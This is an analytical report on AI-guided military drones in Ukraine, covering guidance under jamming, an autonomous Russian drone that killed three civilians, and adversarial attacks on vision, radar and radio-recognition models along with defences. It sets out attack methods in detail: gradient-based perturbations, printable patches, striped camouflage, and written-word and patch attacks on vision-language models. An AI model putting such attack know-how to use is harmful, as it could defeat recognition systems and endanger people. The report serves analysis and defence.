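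A tracker can follow an object without identifying it. The Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, locks onto a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it as a tank or a van. This takes little computing power, but a tracker can switch from one object to another. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a more expensive Russian drone, the Lancet-3, locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

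Adding a recognition model lets the drone detect vehicles by itself and find one again after losing it. But trees confuse such systems, and they sometimes mistake glinting puddles for vehicles, according to an article from the think tank CEPA. Operators therefore have to double-check the automatic locks, which requires a working link.

The pilot therefore has to mark the target before the drone reaches the jammed area. According to RBC-Ukraine, The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module guides the last 400–500 metres. If the jammer covers 200–300 metres, the pilot has 100–300 metres of flight to find and mark the target. At 20 metres per second that is 5 to 15 seconds, and CSIS mentions signal delays of two to three seconds. A jammer with four times the power would cover twice the radius and could remove the margin.

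Locking on from further away would restore it, but sources disagree about how far is possible. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited in an Institute for the Study of War assessment said in May 2025 that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres. Differences between cameras might explain the disagreement. At 500 metres, a camera with a 90-degree view and images 640 pixels wide covers a kilometre of ground, so a six-metre truck is about four pixels long. A lens with a narrower view enlarges the truck but makes it harder to find. Tripling the resolution in both directions also makes the truck span more pixels, but gives the computer nine times as many to process.

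The head of another Ukrainian manufacturer said in summer 2024 that Russia had also moved its jammers from near the target to the front line, which made it hard for drones to stay connected after launch. A tracker doesn't help if the drone loses contact with its operator before the target comes into view.

### Matching the ground to a stored map

To cross a wide jammed area, a drone needs to navigate without satellite signals or an operator. One method is to load satellite images of the route before take-off. In flight, the computer compares the camera's view of the ground with these images and looks for the best match.

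From a height of 300 metres, a camera with a 60-degree view covers a strip about 350 metres wide. If the image is 640 pixels across, each pixel spans about half a metre, so a good match can give the position to within a few metres. Accuracy falls with height, because a one-degree error in the computer's estimate of the camera's tilt shifts the position by 5 metres at a height of 300 metres and by 50 metres at 3,000.

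A related method, visual odometry, measures how the ground moves from one image to the next. It needs no map, but its errors add up over the flight, much like those of inertial sensors. Skydio's version at first worked only below 30 metres, because the ground showed too little usable detail from higher up. The company later extended it to 300 metres.

An industry representative told CSIS that some of Ukraine's long-range drones match camera images to stored terrain data. These drones must cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 km wide along the border, and their routes often have more than 1,000 waypoints. Ukrainian officials declined to comment on the technology. The best known of these drones, the Lyutyi, still needed mainly manual control on its final approach.

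Terrain matching can fail in several ordinary conditions.

| Condition | Why matching fails | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Night | An ordinary camera collects too little light | A thermal camera, although its images look different from stored daylight ones |
| Snow | It hides field edges and small roads | Stored winter images, or a route along rivers and forests |
| Cloud or fog | It hides the ground | Flying lower, within reach of more weapons |
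| Changed ground | Shelling, harvests or building work make the stored images out of date | Recent satellite images |
| Water, steppe or large fields | The ground has few distinct features, or many similar ones | A route over more distinctive ground |

These failures get worse the longer they last, because inertial drift builds up between matches. The computer then has to search a far larger part of the map, with many more places that look alike. Some Russian drones also carry a laser altimeter, which measures the height of the ground below and works in the dark, but it is less useful over flat steppe, where the height varies little.

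### Hit rates and who counted them

Operators told CSIS for its 2025 study that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10–15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually manage 30–50%. According to the study, on-board guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%.

These estimates come from interviews, not from a count of flights. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but CSIS's interviewees included firms that sell such systems. Pilot skill may also explain part of the difference. If units gave the first modules to their best pilots, who were already hitting their targets 30–50% of the time, the modules would have roughly doubled the rate.

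CSIS adds that hitting a target now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This is probably the same estimate in another form, since one hit takes an average of about eight drones at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

RBC-Ukraine, citing a report in Le Monde, says that all of the first ten TFL-1 launches hit their targets. A system with a 75% hit rate would do that about once in 18 such trials, so this small trial is compatible with CSIS's range and doesn't establish a higher hit rate.

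The Institute for the Study of War was more sceptical in June 2025. It found that neither side was using AI drones at scale and that both had turned to fibre while the technology matured. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" and said it worked poorly on short-range drones, especially against moving targets, but normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances.

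A year later, those drones were having the most visible effect. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that AI guidance has "largely solved" the jamming problem, first for FPV drones from 2025 and then for fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes. One of these, the Hornet, costs $5,000 and flies up to 200 km, according to the Kyiv Independent. Bondar reports that every mass-produced variant of Russia's Molniya has basic AI functions, and cites about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025. The Institute's judgement about scale is therefore out of date.

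How often the newer drones hit is less clear. In an opinion article for CEPA in June 2026, Axe wrote that Russian jamming remained largely intact but that Ukraine's general staff was reporting more than 300 strikes on trucks a day by late May. That rate would mean more than 9,000 strikes a month. RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute, reports 130 analyst-assessed strikes on logistics vehicles in May by drones of this range.

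The figures differ by a factor of about 70, but they don't measure the same thing. The general staff's total comes from one side in the war and may include other weapons. The outside analysts' count is best read as a minimum, because they can probably confirm only a small share of strikes. Neither figure includes the number of launches, so neither gives a hit rate. The evidence that on-board guidance now works under jamming is fairly strong, but estimates of the improvement still come mostly from interviews.

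### The drones over Zaporizhzhia

In all these systems a person picks the target and the computer completes the approach. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators say no person made the final choice. The New York Times reported their findings in August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarise them.

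According to the investigators, an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, in this case the petrol station. On the way, it can use stored images of the terrain to stay on course. Near its destination, a recognition model searches the camera's images for a type of object it was trained to detect, reportedly propane tanks in this case, and the drone steers at one. On 6 July the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there. Its computer was a Jetson Orin, a civilian Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars.

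The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators also say they found terrain images and a list of target types on an unencrypted module. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones over the city since May.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody could steer the drones or call them off. They don't prove that a computer chose the target, since a missile flying to fixed coordinates needs no operator either. The evidence for that is the cameras, the computers and the recovered code, and the analysis of the code comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones, and Nvidia confirmed that their photographs showed its module. The newspaper's article doesn't show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people.

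Meduza identifies the drones as Molniyas. If that is correct, they could do much more than the mass-produced version, which follows an object that an operator has marked. They more closely resemble another Russian drone, the V2U. Bondar reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, while those recovered in October and November had no means of communication. In one reported case in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked.

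Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that the July deaths are believed to be the first that Russia has inflicted with no human in the loop. Ukraine may have done the same about two years earlier, when, according to Toggweiler in *Ukraine*, a Ukrainian unit's autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers in a test.

### The price of cutting the link

A drone with no radio can't be jammed, and defenders can't detect it by its transmissions. But its success then depends on its camera and recognition model. The same camera may be used for navigation, recognition and the final approach, so fog or smoke can defeat all three at once. The model may also fail to recognize disguised targets.

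The onboard computer also has to be small, and cheap enough to lose with the drone. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so that the models can run on inexpensive chips. The model has to be fast too, because a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres if processing an image takes half a second.

The greatest loss may be the chance to correct a mistake, and that loss is larger the earlier human control ends. A drone that locks on at 450 metres and flies at 20 metres per second is on its own for about 22 seconds, just after a person has chosen the target. A drone without an antenna that flies 30 km at 100 km/h is on its own for 18 minutes. People may arrive at the target in that time, and nobody can call the drone back.

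The main argument for keeping a link is that an operator who can still see the video may notice that the supposed vehicle is a puddle, or that a bus has stopped beside the target. Commanders also want the video to find out what the drone hit, among other things. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that pilots in Ukraine still fly the drones manually until the last stretch, and that full autonomy is hardly desirable militarily even if it is technically possible. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely.

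Units under heavy jamming can reply that they have no dependable link to keep. A drone that must wait for confirmation often won't get it, and one that loses its link without any guidance may crash in an unintended place. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which retells a Reuters report, quotes a pilot who hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 km away. The pilot said there was "absolutely no way" of reaching it without the added guidance.

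That reply justifies letting a drone finish its approach without a control link after a person has marked the target. It is a weaker argument for removing the antenna, because a drone can carry both a radio and a tracker, which lets the operator abort whenever the signal gets through. However, a drone that transmits is easier to detect. At distances of up to about 50 km, fibre avoids this problem and keeps a person in control, for roughly the price of several ordinary FPV drones.

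Another compromise is to limit where a drone may choose its own targets. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that selected and bombed a target but relied on a map that a person had drawn. Such a map could keep a drone away from a hospital, but it wouldn't show an ambulance that drove into the permitted area after take-off.

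## Deceiving image recognition

An enemy who can no longer reach a drone by radio can still change the scene in front of its camera.

A typical recognition model draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software keeps only the boxes that score above a threshold, such as 0.5. The enemy can hide a truck by pushing the score of every box on it below the threshold, which causes a missed detection. A false alarm takes only one box that scores above the threshold where there is no truck. The drone's owner can lower the threshold to find more hidden trucks, but this also causes more false alarms.

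If the recognition system misses a truck, the truck delivers its cargo. A false alarm can waste a drone or an analyst's time or, if no person checks it, lead to an attack on a civilian vehicle.

### Nets, smoke and decoys

Armies were hiding and inventing targets long before AI, and the old methods still compete with the new one.

| Measure | Effect | Does it fool people too? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
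| Netting, branches, dull paint | Hides a vehicle, or makes its type hard to tell | Yes | Nets and branches get in the way of driving, and heat may show through |
| Smoke | Hides everything behind it | Yes | Lasts minutes and shows that something is there |
| Decoy | Invents a target | Yes | Has to look right to every sensor the enemy uses |
| Adversarial pattern | Hides or invents a target | Usually not | May work only on some models, from some distances and angles |

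Ordinary camouflage can confuse a model without hiding the vehicle. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) includes a test set of 303 web photographs of military vehicles under foliage, nets or multispectral camouflage, which is designed to work against other sensors as well as ordinary cameras. Most are close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle is still plainly visible, but it is hard to tell a Leopard tank from an American M1A2. The training set has only 24 pictures of each vehicle type, and for three of the seven types in the camouflage test the researchers found no pictures under multispectral camouflage. An army trying to recognise its enemy's newest camouflage faces a similar shortage of pictures.

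Decoys can deceive both people and image recognition models. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported, citing Ukrainian officials, that wooden copies of HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles after Russian drones spotted the copies and passed on their positions. A model trained on photographs of real launchers has no better basis for telling a good copy from a real launcher than a person watching the video. A thermal camera might show no engine heat, so a decoy may need a heater. Decoys are less economical against cheap drones, since a wooden launcher may cost more than the FPV drone it attracts, but it still draws that drone away from the real launcher.

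### Why small changes can mislead a model

The textbook method for making an adversarial example, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, fits on one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, written as a list of numbers, and x′ is the altered one. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. Training adjusts the model to make L smaller, while the attacker leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the image to make L larger. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which L changes with each number in the image. The attacker uses only the sign of each rate, raising the number by a small amount ε if the rate is positive and lowering it by ε if the rate is negative.

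Tiny changes to an image can fool a model because they all push its score in the same direction. Suppose an image consists of 10,000 numbers, and changing any one of them by ε moves the score by 0.0001. If all the changes push the same way, the score moves by 1.0, which may well change the label. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and move the score by only about 0.01. A model that copes well with images from a grainy camera can therefore still fail when an attacker makes changes no larger than the grain.

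The formula uses the gradient, which an attacker can compute only with full knowledge of the model or a good substitute for it. It also changes every pixel in the image, including the sky. With a real truck, the attacker controls only the surface, so an adversarial patch changes a small area as strongly as necessary rather than the whole image slightly.

### From pixels to paint

Attackers usually search in simulation for a pattern that a printer can reproduce and that still works when distance, angle and light change. Their software randomly shrinks, turns and brightens the pattern thousands of times and looks for the design that works best on average.

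*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured in a simulator how much that robustness reduces an attack's success. The target was a model that labels each pixel of an aerial image as vehicle or background. Patterns fitted separately to each of 24 images succeeded on all 24. A single printable pattern that had to serve every vehicle, height and position succeeded 42% of the time. Seen from nearly overhead, the single pattern succeeded 69% of the time from 19–30 metres, but only 4% from 50–63 metres. It never succeeded when the camera was more than 60 degrees away from straight down.

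This is because a distant camera blurs the pattern's details together. Shrestha and colleagues designed their two-metre panel for images in which it spans about 36 pixels. A cheap drone camera with a 90-degree view and images 640 pixels wide would show that much detail only within about 18 metres, less than a second before impact at 20 metres per second. By then a six-metre truck is more than 100 pixels long, and the model has probably recognised it long before. Larger shapes spread over the whole vehicle would remain visible from further away.

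### What RAND found

The main sceptical evidence comes from RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the US armed forces. In the 2022 report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined US surveillance aircraft searching for a valuable object that an enemy wants to hide. They concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide things pose less risk than academic research implies, and that cheaper and more effective alternatives often exist.

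Their first experiment tested how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a simple model to sort images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten categories, such as cars, dogs and ships, and it was right 73% of the time. Then they attacked it with the formula above, assuming five different levels of attacker knowledge. Where the attacker didn't know the model fully, they computed the attack on a substitute model.

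| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Design, training data and trained values (white-box) | 8% |
| Design and training data | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing among ten categories would be 10% accurate, so even the attacker who knew nothing about the model brought its accuracy most of the way down to chance. Zhang and colleagues recommend protecting trained values and training data, but complete secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy in this experiment, and they acknowledge in a note that the details gave the attacker a minor advantage. The experiment also favored the attacker, who could change every pixel and had training images that closely resembled the defender's. Blurring the attacker's images to make them less similar raised accuracy under attack only from 18% to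 20%.

The second experiment took place at a property in the Mojave Desert. A drone, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 metres), filmed a Jeep driving with printed patches on its roof or on the ground along its route. The researchers had designed the patches with full knowledge of the models. Before printing the patches, they pasted them digitally into test images, and detection scores fell almost to zero.

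Those scores, called mean average precision, fall when a model misses real vehicles and also when it reports false ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper on the trial, also reports recall, which measures only how many of the real vehicles the model finds. For a model trained on images of a Humvee, the larger patch cut mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.02 but recall only from 0.77 to 0.73. The model still found nearly as many real Humvees, but it also reported many that weren't there. For a model trained on aerial images of cars, recall fell from 0.62 to 0.01, although a patch of random noise the same size cut it to 0.38 by covering part of the image.

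The printed patches did far worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, they could disturb the models from low altitude, for example by making a model report the Jeep as two objects, but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres). Hartnett and colleagues write that they couldn't find any frame in which the patches worked as intended. The two accounts may use different standards, since a model that reports the Jeep as two objects has still detected it.

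Size was probably the main problem. One of the models had learned from satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents a square 48 metres across. The researchers printed it 1.2 metres across, one-fortieth of that width. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its original size cancelled its effect. Only one of the patches had been trained at varying sizes. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that even a much better-funded attempt would fail under a wide range of conditions, but they call this conjecture.

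The result is also specific to long-range aerial surveillance. In RAND's scenario, aircraft look from as far as 250 kilometres away, whereas an attack drone picks out its target from a few hundred metres. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the surveillance distances. They studied only how to hide objects and left false alarms for later work, though false alarms may be easier to cause. Their printed patches produced many false detections when photographed close up with mobile phones.

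### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a very good patch wouldn't hide a moving vehicle for long. If the patch works in 99% of video frames, the model still detects the vehicle in one frame out of a hundred, or about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. They consider that enough for clever software to track the vehicle.

The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated, as a note in their report acknowledges. But two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a pattern that fools the model in the first will probably fool it in the second. If each success or failure instead lasts three seconds, the patch still works 99% of the time, but detections come in three-second bursts about five minutes apart.

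An attack drone that approaches a truck from 450 metres in 22 seconds has about 660 frames in which to find it. If the frames are independent, the patch has a 0.1% chance of hiding the truck the whole way. If the outcome changes only every three seconds, the approach amounts to about seven independent trials, and the chance rises to 93%.

Some evidence suggests that failures do last. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving models that read both images and language, using patches placed on roadside advertisements in a simulator. Each approach to an advertisement was sampled in 8–12 frames, half a second apart. The models recommended a dangerous action in about 75% of frames with the patches, compared with 4–6% without them. The longest unbroken run of failures averaged 6.2–7.8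 frames, or more than three seconds. If frames failed independently at the 75% rate, the longest run would average only about five or six, so the failures seem to cluster, at least in this simulator.

An approaching drone probably falls in between. The truck grows from a few pixels to fill the image, and a pattern that works at one size may fail at another, so the model gets several fairly independent chances to recognize it. An aircraft circling at a steady height gets fewer because its view changes slowly. So the 3.3-second estimate is least reliable for steady surveillance, the case RAND was studying.

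### Trials since 2022

Attacks worked better in some later trials. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put paper patches about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of real cars. They filmed the cars from the top of a ten-storey building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. From the building, the detection model's average confidence fell to 20–34% of its normal level. From the drone, it fell to 21%, 51% and 75% in three tests. Strips of patterned paper on the ground around a car had been the strongest attack in digital tests but were weaker in physical tests, perhaps because small errors in placement matter more. The strips would also have no effect once the car drove away.

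These patches were no larger than RAND's and worked from higher up, so 100 feet isn't a general limit. But a patch can lower the model's confidence without hiding the car. If a car normally scores 0.9, a fall to 20% of that leaves 0.18, which is below most detection thresholds, while a fall to 75% leaves 0.68, which is above most of them. Part of the drop also comes from covering the roof, whatever the pattern. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random roof patch cut the detection score from 56% to 20%, and the optimised one cut it to 6%. Their outdoor results include no random patch for comparison.

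Shrestha and colleagues did make such comparisons, and got much weaker results against models that draw boxes. Even in simulation, their patterns beat an ordinary decal of the same size by at most 2.6 percentage points. They also printed a pattern, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from the equivalent of about 21–49 metres. None of the 21 attempts succeeded. This is not decisive, because the simulated success rate against the pixel-labelling model was only 12% from nearly overhead, and at that rate 21 attempts would all fail about 7% of the time. The researchers warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

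Patterns that cover the whole vehicle look more dangerous. In *R-PGA* (2026), a camouflage pattern on a 1:24 scale model car cut detection precision from 0.91 to 0.28 on average. The pattern worked best in normal light, where precision fell to 0.18, and worst in dim light, where it fell to 0.36. However, the camera was 20–50 centimetres away, equivalent to only 5–12 metres from a real car.

Adversarial patterns can also hide people from detection models. According to *AdvTiles* (2026), clothing with such a pattern defeated person detection more than 90% of the time from most angles, while ordinary camouflage clothing had almost no effect on the model. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested a sheet of A4 paper on a pedestrian's chest, filmed from an approaching car. The model detected the person with more than 90% confidence when the sheet was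 blank, but failed to when it carried the printed pattern. A soldier in a field is usually further from the camera and may be lying down, so neither result shows that such patterns would work against a drone.

Most of these attackers knew the model they were attacking. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists 29 attacks on machine vision, 20 of which assume full access to the model. Only one combines a physical attack, no access to the model and real-world data, the situation an army faces until it captures an enemy drone.

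An attack designed on one model can also work on others, which partly makes up for not knowing the target model. The vehicle camouflage in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) cut detection precision by at least 47% on models not used to design it. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns of irregular polygons in a limited set of colours, much closer to what armies already paint on equipment. These patterns worked on several generations of one popular family of models, but only in digital tests, and the paper does not claim that they would hide anything in reality.

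### Zebra stripes on Russian trucks

By June 2026, Russia was painting military vehicles with bold stripes, apparently to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones. The stripes resemble the "dazzle" patterns on ships in the First World War, which were meant to make a ship's course and speed harder to judge, not to hide the ship. In *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple quotes Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, who thinks the paint may work better than many people realise. He says it pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the model learned from.

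An adversarial pattern in the strict sense is calculated from a model's gradient. Bold stripes are not, which makes them weaker against a particular model but possibly more practical, because they remain visible from far away and painting them takes no knowledge of the drone.

Novak (2026), in *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, notes that many people doubt the stripes' usefulness because human operators still take part in key decisions, and a striped truck is easy for a person to notice. It may also be easy to follow automatically, since a tracker doesn't need to identify the object as a truck and strong contrast probably helps it. The stripes should matter most when a drone has to find a vehicle by itself. None of these reports compares losses of striped and plain trucks, so the size of the effect is unknown.

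### Words as an attack

Models that process both images and language can also be fooled by writing in the scene. In 2021 OpenAI researchers put a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and the company's model CLIP identified the apple as an iPod. CLIP had learned from captioned pictures, where a written word is often a good clue to what the picture shows.

In principle, "SCHOOL BUS" in large letters on a military truck could mislead such a model in the same way, without any mathematics. The small models on cheap drones usually just draw boxes around a few types of object and can't read, so the risk is greater for larger models that analyse video at a headquarters. Those models are also vulnerable to patches without words. Fernandez and colleagues used abstract patterns to reduce the share of frames in which one of three models mentioned the pedestrian at a crossing from 92% to 21%. The attack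 took about 6,000 queries and required no access to the model's workings.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. As the model trains, software repeatedly generates attacks on its current version and adds the altered images, with their correct labels, to the training data. The model learns to rely less on features that an attacker can easily change.

The improvement is large but incomplete, and the method can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Madry and colleagues published the standard version in 2018, using the same set of tiny images that RAND used. Other researchers have since improved on it with larger models and much more training.

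| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (Madry and colleagues) | 95% | 4% |
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 87% | 46% |
| Adversarial training on a much larger scale (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) | 94% | 74% |

The two groups tested their models with different attacks, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. All three results are for slight changes to a whole image. A model that resists those can still fail against a bold patch unless its training included patches. The method also works better with larger models, but a cheap drone needs a small, fast one.

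RAND tested two other ideas on its own small model, and neither looks attractive for a drone. The first was to divide the training data among three models, use one and keep the others in reserve in case the enemy stole it. But each model then had less to learn from, and accuracy under a black-box attack was 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The second was to scramble the pixels in a secret way before the model processed them, which made attacks much less effective but cut accuracy on clean images by 20%.

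### Finding the patch, or changing the picture

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and looks for signs of an attack. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024), written for driverless cars, compares the model's output in two frames half a second apart. If a patch comes into view and several detections vanish, the outputs differ more than usual, and the software searches for the patch and masks it. The measured difference averaged 46.9 when a patch had appeared and 25.5 when none had. If the values around each average are normally distributed, a threshold of 38 would miss about 3% of patches and raise a false alarm in about 2% of clean comparisons. At two comparisons per second, a false alarm would occur roughly every 20 seconds, which is tolerable because it only triggers the search.

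The method relies on detections vanishing, but a truck that carries its patch from the moment it comes into view may never have been detected in the first place. A drone is better placed than a car in one respect, because it may recognise the truck from far away, where the pattern is too small to work, and then lose it on the way in. That sudden loss would be suspicious. Searching for the patch by its fine texture may not work well either. Shrestha and colleagues suggest, but haven't checked, that patterns designed to survive distance and printing have less of that texture than the patterns researchers usually use to test such defences.

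A cheaper option, which Zhang and colleagues recommend, is to run the model on the same picture at several sizes. A patch that works at one size often fails at a slightly different one, which is why their own attack failed. But an attacker can train the patch at many sizes. Woo and Lee trained theirs with random changes of scale, and some worked at both heights. The model also has to run once for each size, so using three sizes cuts the number of frames a drone can process to about a third.

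### Retraining on the new paint

Once an army knows about a particular pattern, it can add pictures of it to the training data. For this reason, Humphreys expects any specific paint job to stop working soon, and Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it. That is optimistic, because the defender still has to collect enough pictures, train the model and install it on drones already with their units, while the enemy only has to change the colour of the paint.

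Defenders can prepare a model for new paint schemes before they appear. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* tests whether AI-edited pictures can make a model less sensitive to changes in a vehicle's appearance. Edited pictures can cover many more variations than an army could photograph, but they can't include a trick that no defender has thought of.

Patterns that hide a vehicle from the model are harder to discover than decoys that cause false alarms. Somebody eventually finds a wooden launcher in the wreckage, but a successful hiding pattern leaves nothing to investigate. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions* (Alhajjar, 2022) recommends keeping people involved because they can recognise an attack that fools the model. A person watching live video will notice a zebra-striped truck. But if analysts check only the vehicles that the model reports,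 as in RAND's scenario, they won't see the ones it missed. To find those, somebody has to regularly check a sample of the video in which the model found nothing.

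## Deceiving radar and radio-signal recognition

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, so printed patterns don't fool it. It also works at night and through cloud and smoke, when cameras are of little use. Armies can also find an enemy by its radio transmissions. AI models now sort both radar images and radio signals, so an opponent has reason to attack these models too.

### How radar produces an image

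A small antenna gives a blurred image. Using 3-centimetre waves, a one-metre antenna spreads its beam about 150 metres wide at a distance of 5 km, too wide to separate two parked trucks. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) gets around this by moving. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses along its path and records the echoes, and a computer combines them as though one very long antenna had received them all. To show details 30 centimetres across at 5 km, the path has to be about

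(0.03 × 5,000) / (2 × 0.3) = 250 metres

long, which takes an aircraft five seconds at 50 metres per second.

In the resulting greyscale image, surfaces that reflect the waves back towards the radar look bright, and smooth surfaces that deflect them elsewhere look dark. Vehicles are usually bright because they have many metal surfaces at right angles. People need special training to read these images, which is why Zhang and colleagues at RAND call this a tempting task for AI. Researchers mostly use the same kinds of models for these images as for photographs.

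Models that identify vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images are more than 99% accurate on MSTAR, a US military collection from the 1990s with ten types of vehicle. But each image is cropped around a single vehicle, and *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) points out that all the images of a given type show the same scene from different angles. A model could therefore learn to recognise the background instead of the vehicle. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports that SAR models do rely heavily on the background, which can make them look more resistant to attacks on the vehicle than they are.

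### How models sort radio signals

A digital receiver records a radio wave as a series of number pairs, each giving the wave's strength and phase (the point it has reached in its cycle) at one moment. A model can work on these pairs directly, on a picture of how the signal's frequencies change over time, or on features chosen by engineers. The usual task is to recognise the modulation, the way the transmitter varies the wave. For example, a radar pulse may sweep steadily from one frequency to another, and a data link may switch phase to send ones and zeros.

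Padhya, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *CNN-LSTM Hybrid Architecture for Over-the-Air Automatic Modulation Classification Using SDR*, report 93% accuracy for a model that they also tried on signals received over the air. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, list extra complications for radar signals: frequency shifts caused by moving targets, unwanted echoes from the surroundings, and differences in how objects scatter the waves.

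### Transmitting into the receiver

An opponent usually has to change something in the scene to fool a camera. But a radar's receiver accepts radio energy from anyone who transmits in its band, so an opponent can send a false signal straight into it.

Distance favours the opponent. The radar's pulse weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance. A signal sent from the target makes only one trip and falls with the square. If the opponent uses a simple antenna, its signal is stronger than the echo by a factor of

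4πR² × P_J / (P_R × G × σ)

where R is the distance, P_J and P_R are the powers of the opponent's transmitter and the radar, G is how strongly the radar's antenna concentrates its beam, and σ is the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how large it appears to radar. Take a 1,000-watt radar with a G of 1,000, and a vehicle with a cross-section of 10 square metres at a distance of 10 km. A transmitter of 8 milliwatts would match the echo.

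That figure applies only if the false signal closely resembles the radar's own pulse. The radar compares everything it receives with the pulse it sent, which suppresses ordinary noise. Digital radio frequency memory (DRFM) devices get past this comparison by recording the pulse and sending back a copy. A delay of one microsecond makes a false target appear 150 metres behind the device, and sending many copies creates many false targets.

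*AWSPNet* (2025) lists several such techniques, including range-gate pull-off. The device first returns a strong copy of the radar's pulse with almost no delay, then slowly lengthens the delay so that the radar tracks the copy away from the real aircraft. A spoofer can gradually capture a satellite navigation receiver in a similar way. A radar can respond by varying its pulses, so that a copy of an old pulse no longer matches. The device then has to wait for each new pulse, so its false targets can appear only behind it. *AWSPNet* also proposes a defence, a trained AI model that recognises targets and suppresses jamming.

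### RAND's corner reflectors

An opponent can also add radar energy without a transmitter by using a corner reflector. Its three metal plates, set at right angles, bounce a wave back the way it came. According to Zhang and colleagues, a reflector only a foot (30 centimetres) wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres.

They tested reflectors in simulation by adding computed reflections to larger SAR scenes with MSTAR vehicles pasted in. Their model had to find each vehicle and identify its type.

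| Reflectors | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| On the vehicles | 32% |
| At random places in the scene | 57% |
| On the vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide something. The defender can retrain the model, and a bright spot may prompt someone to send a camera for a closer look. However, the researchers tested retraining only against reflectors at the centre of a vehicle, and an enemy could place them elsewhere. They also didn't test larger reflectors, which they expect could cover a vehicle's image completely.

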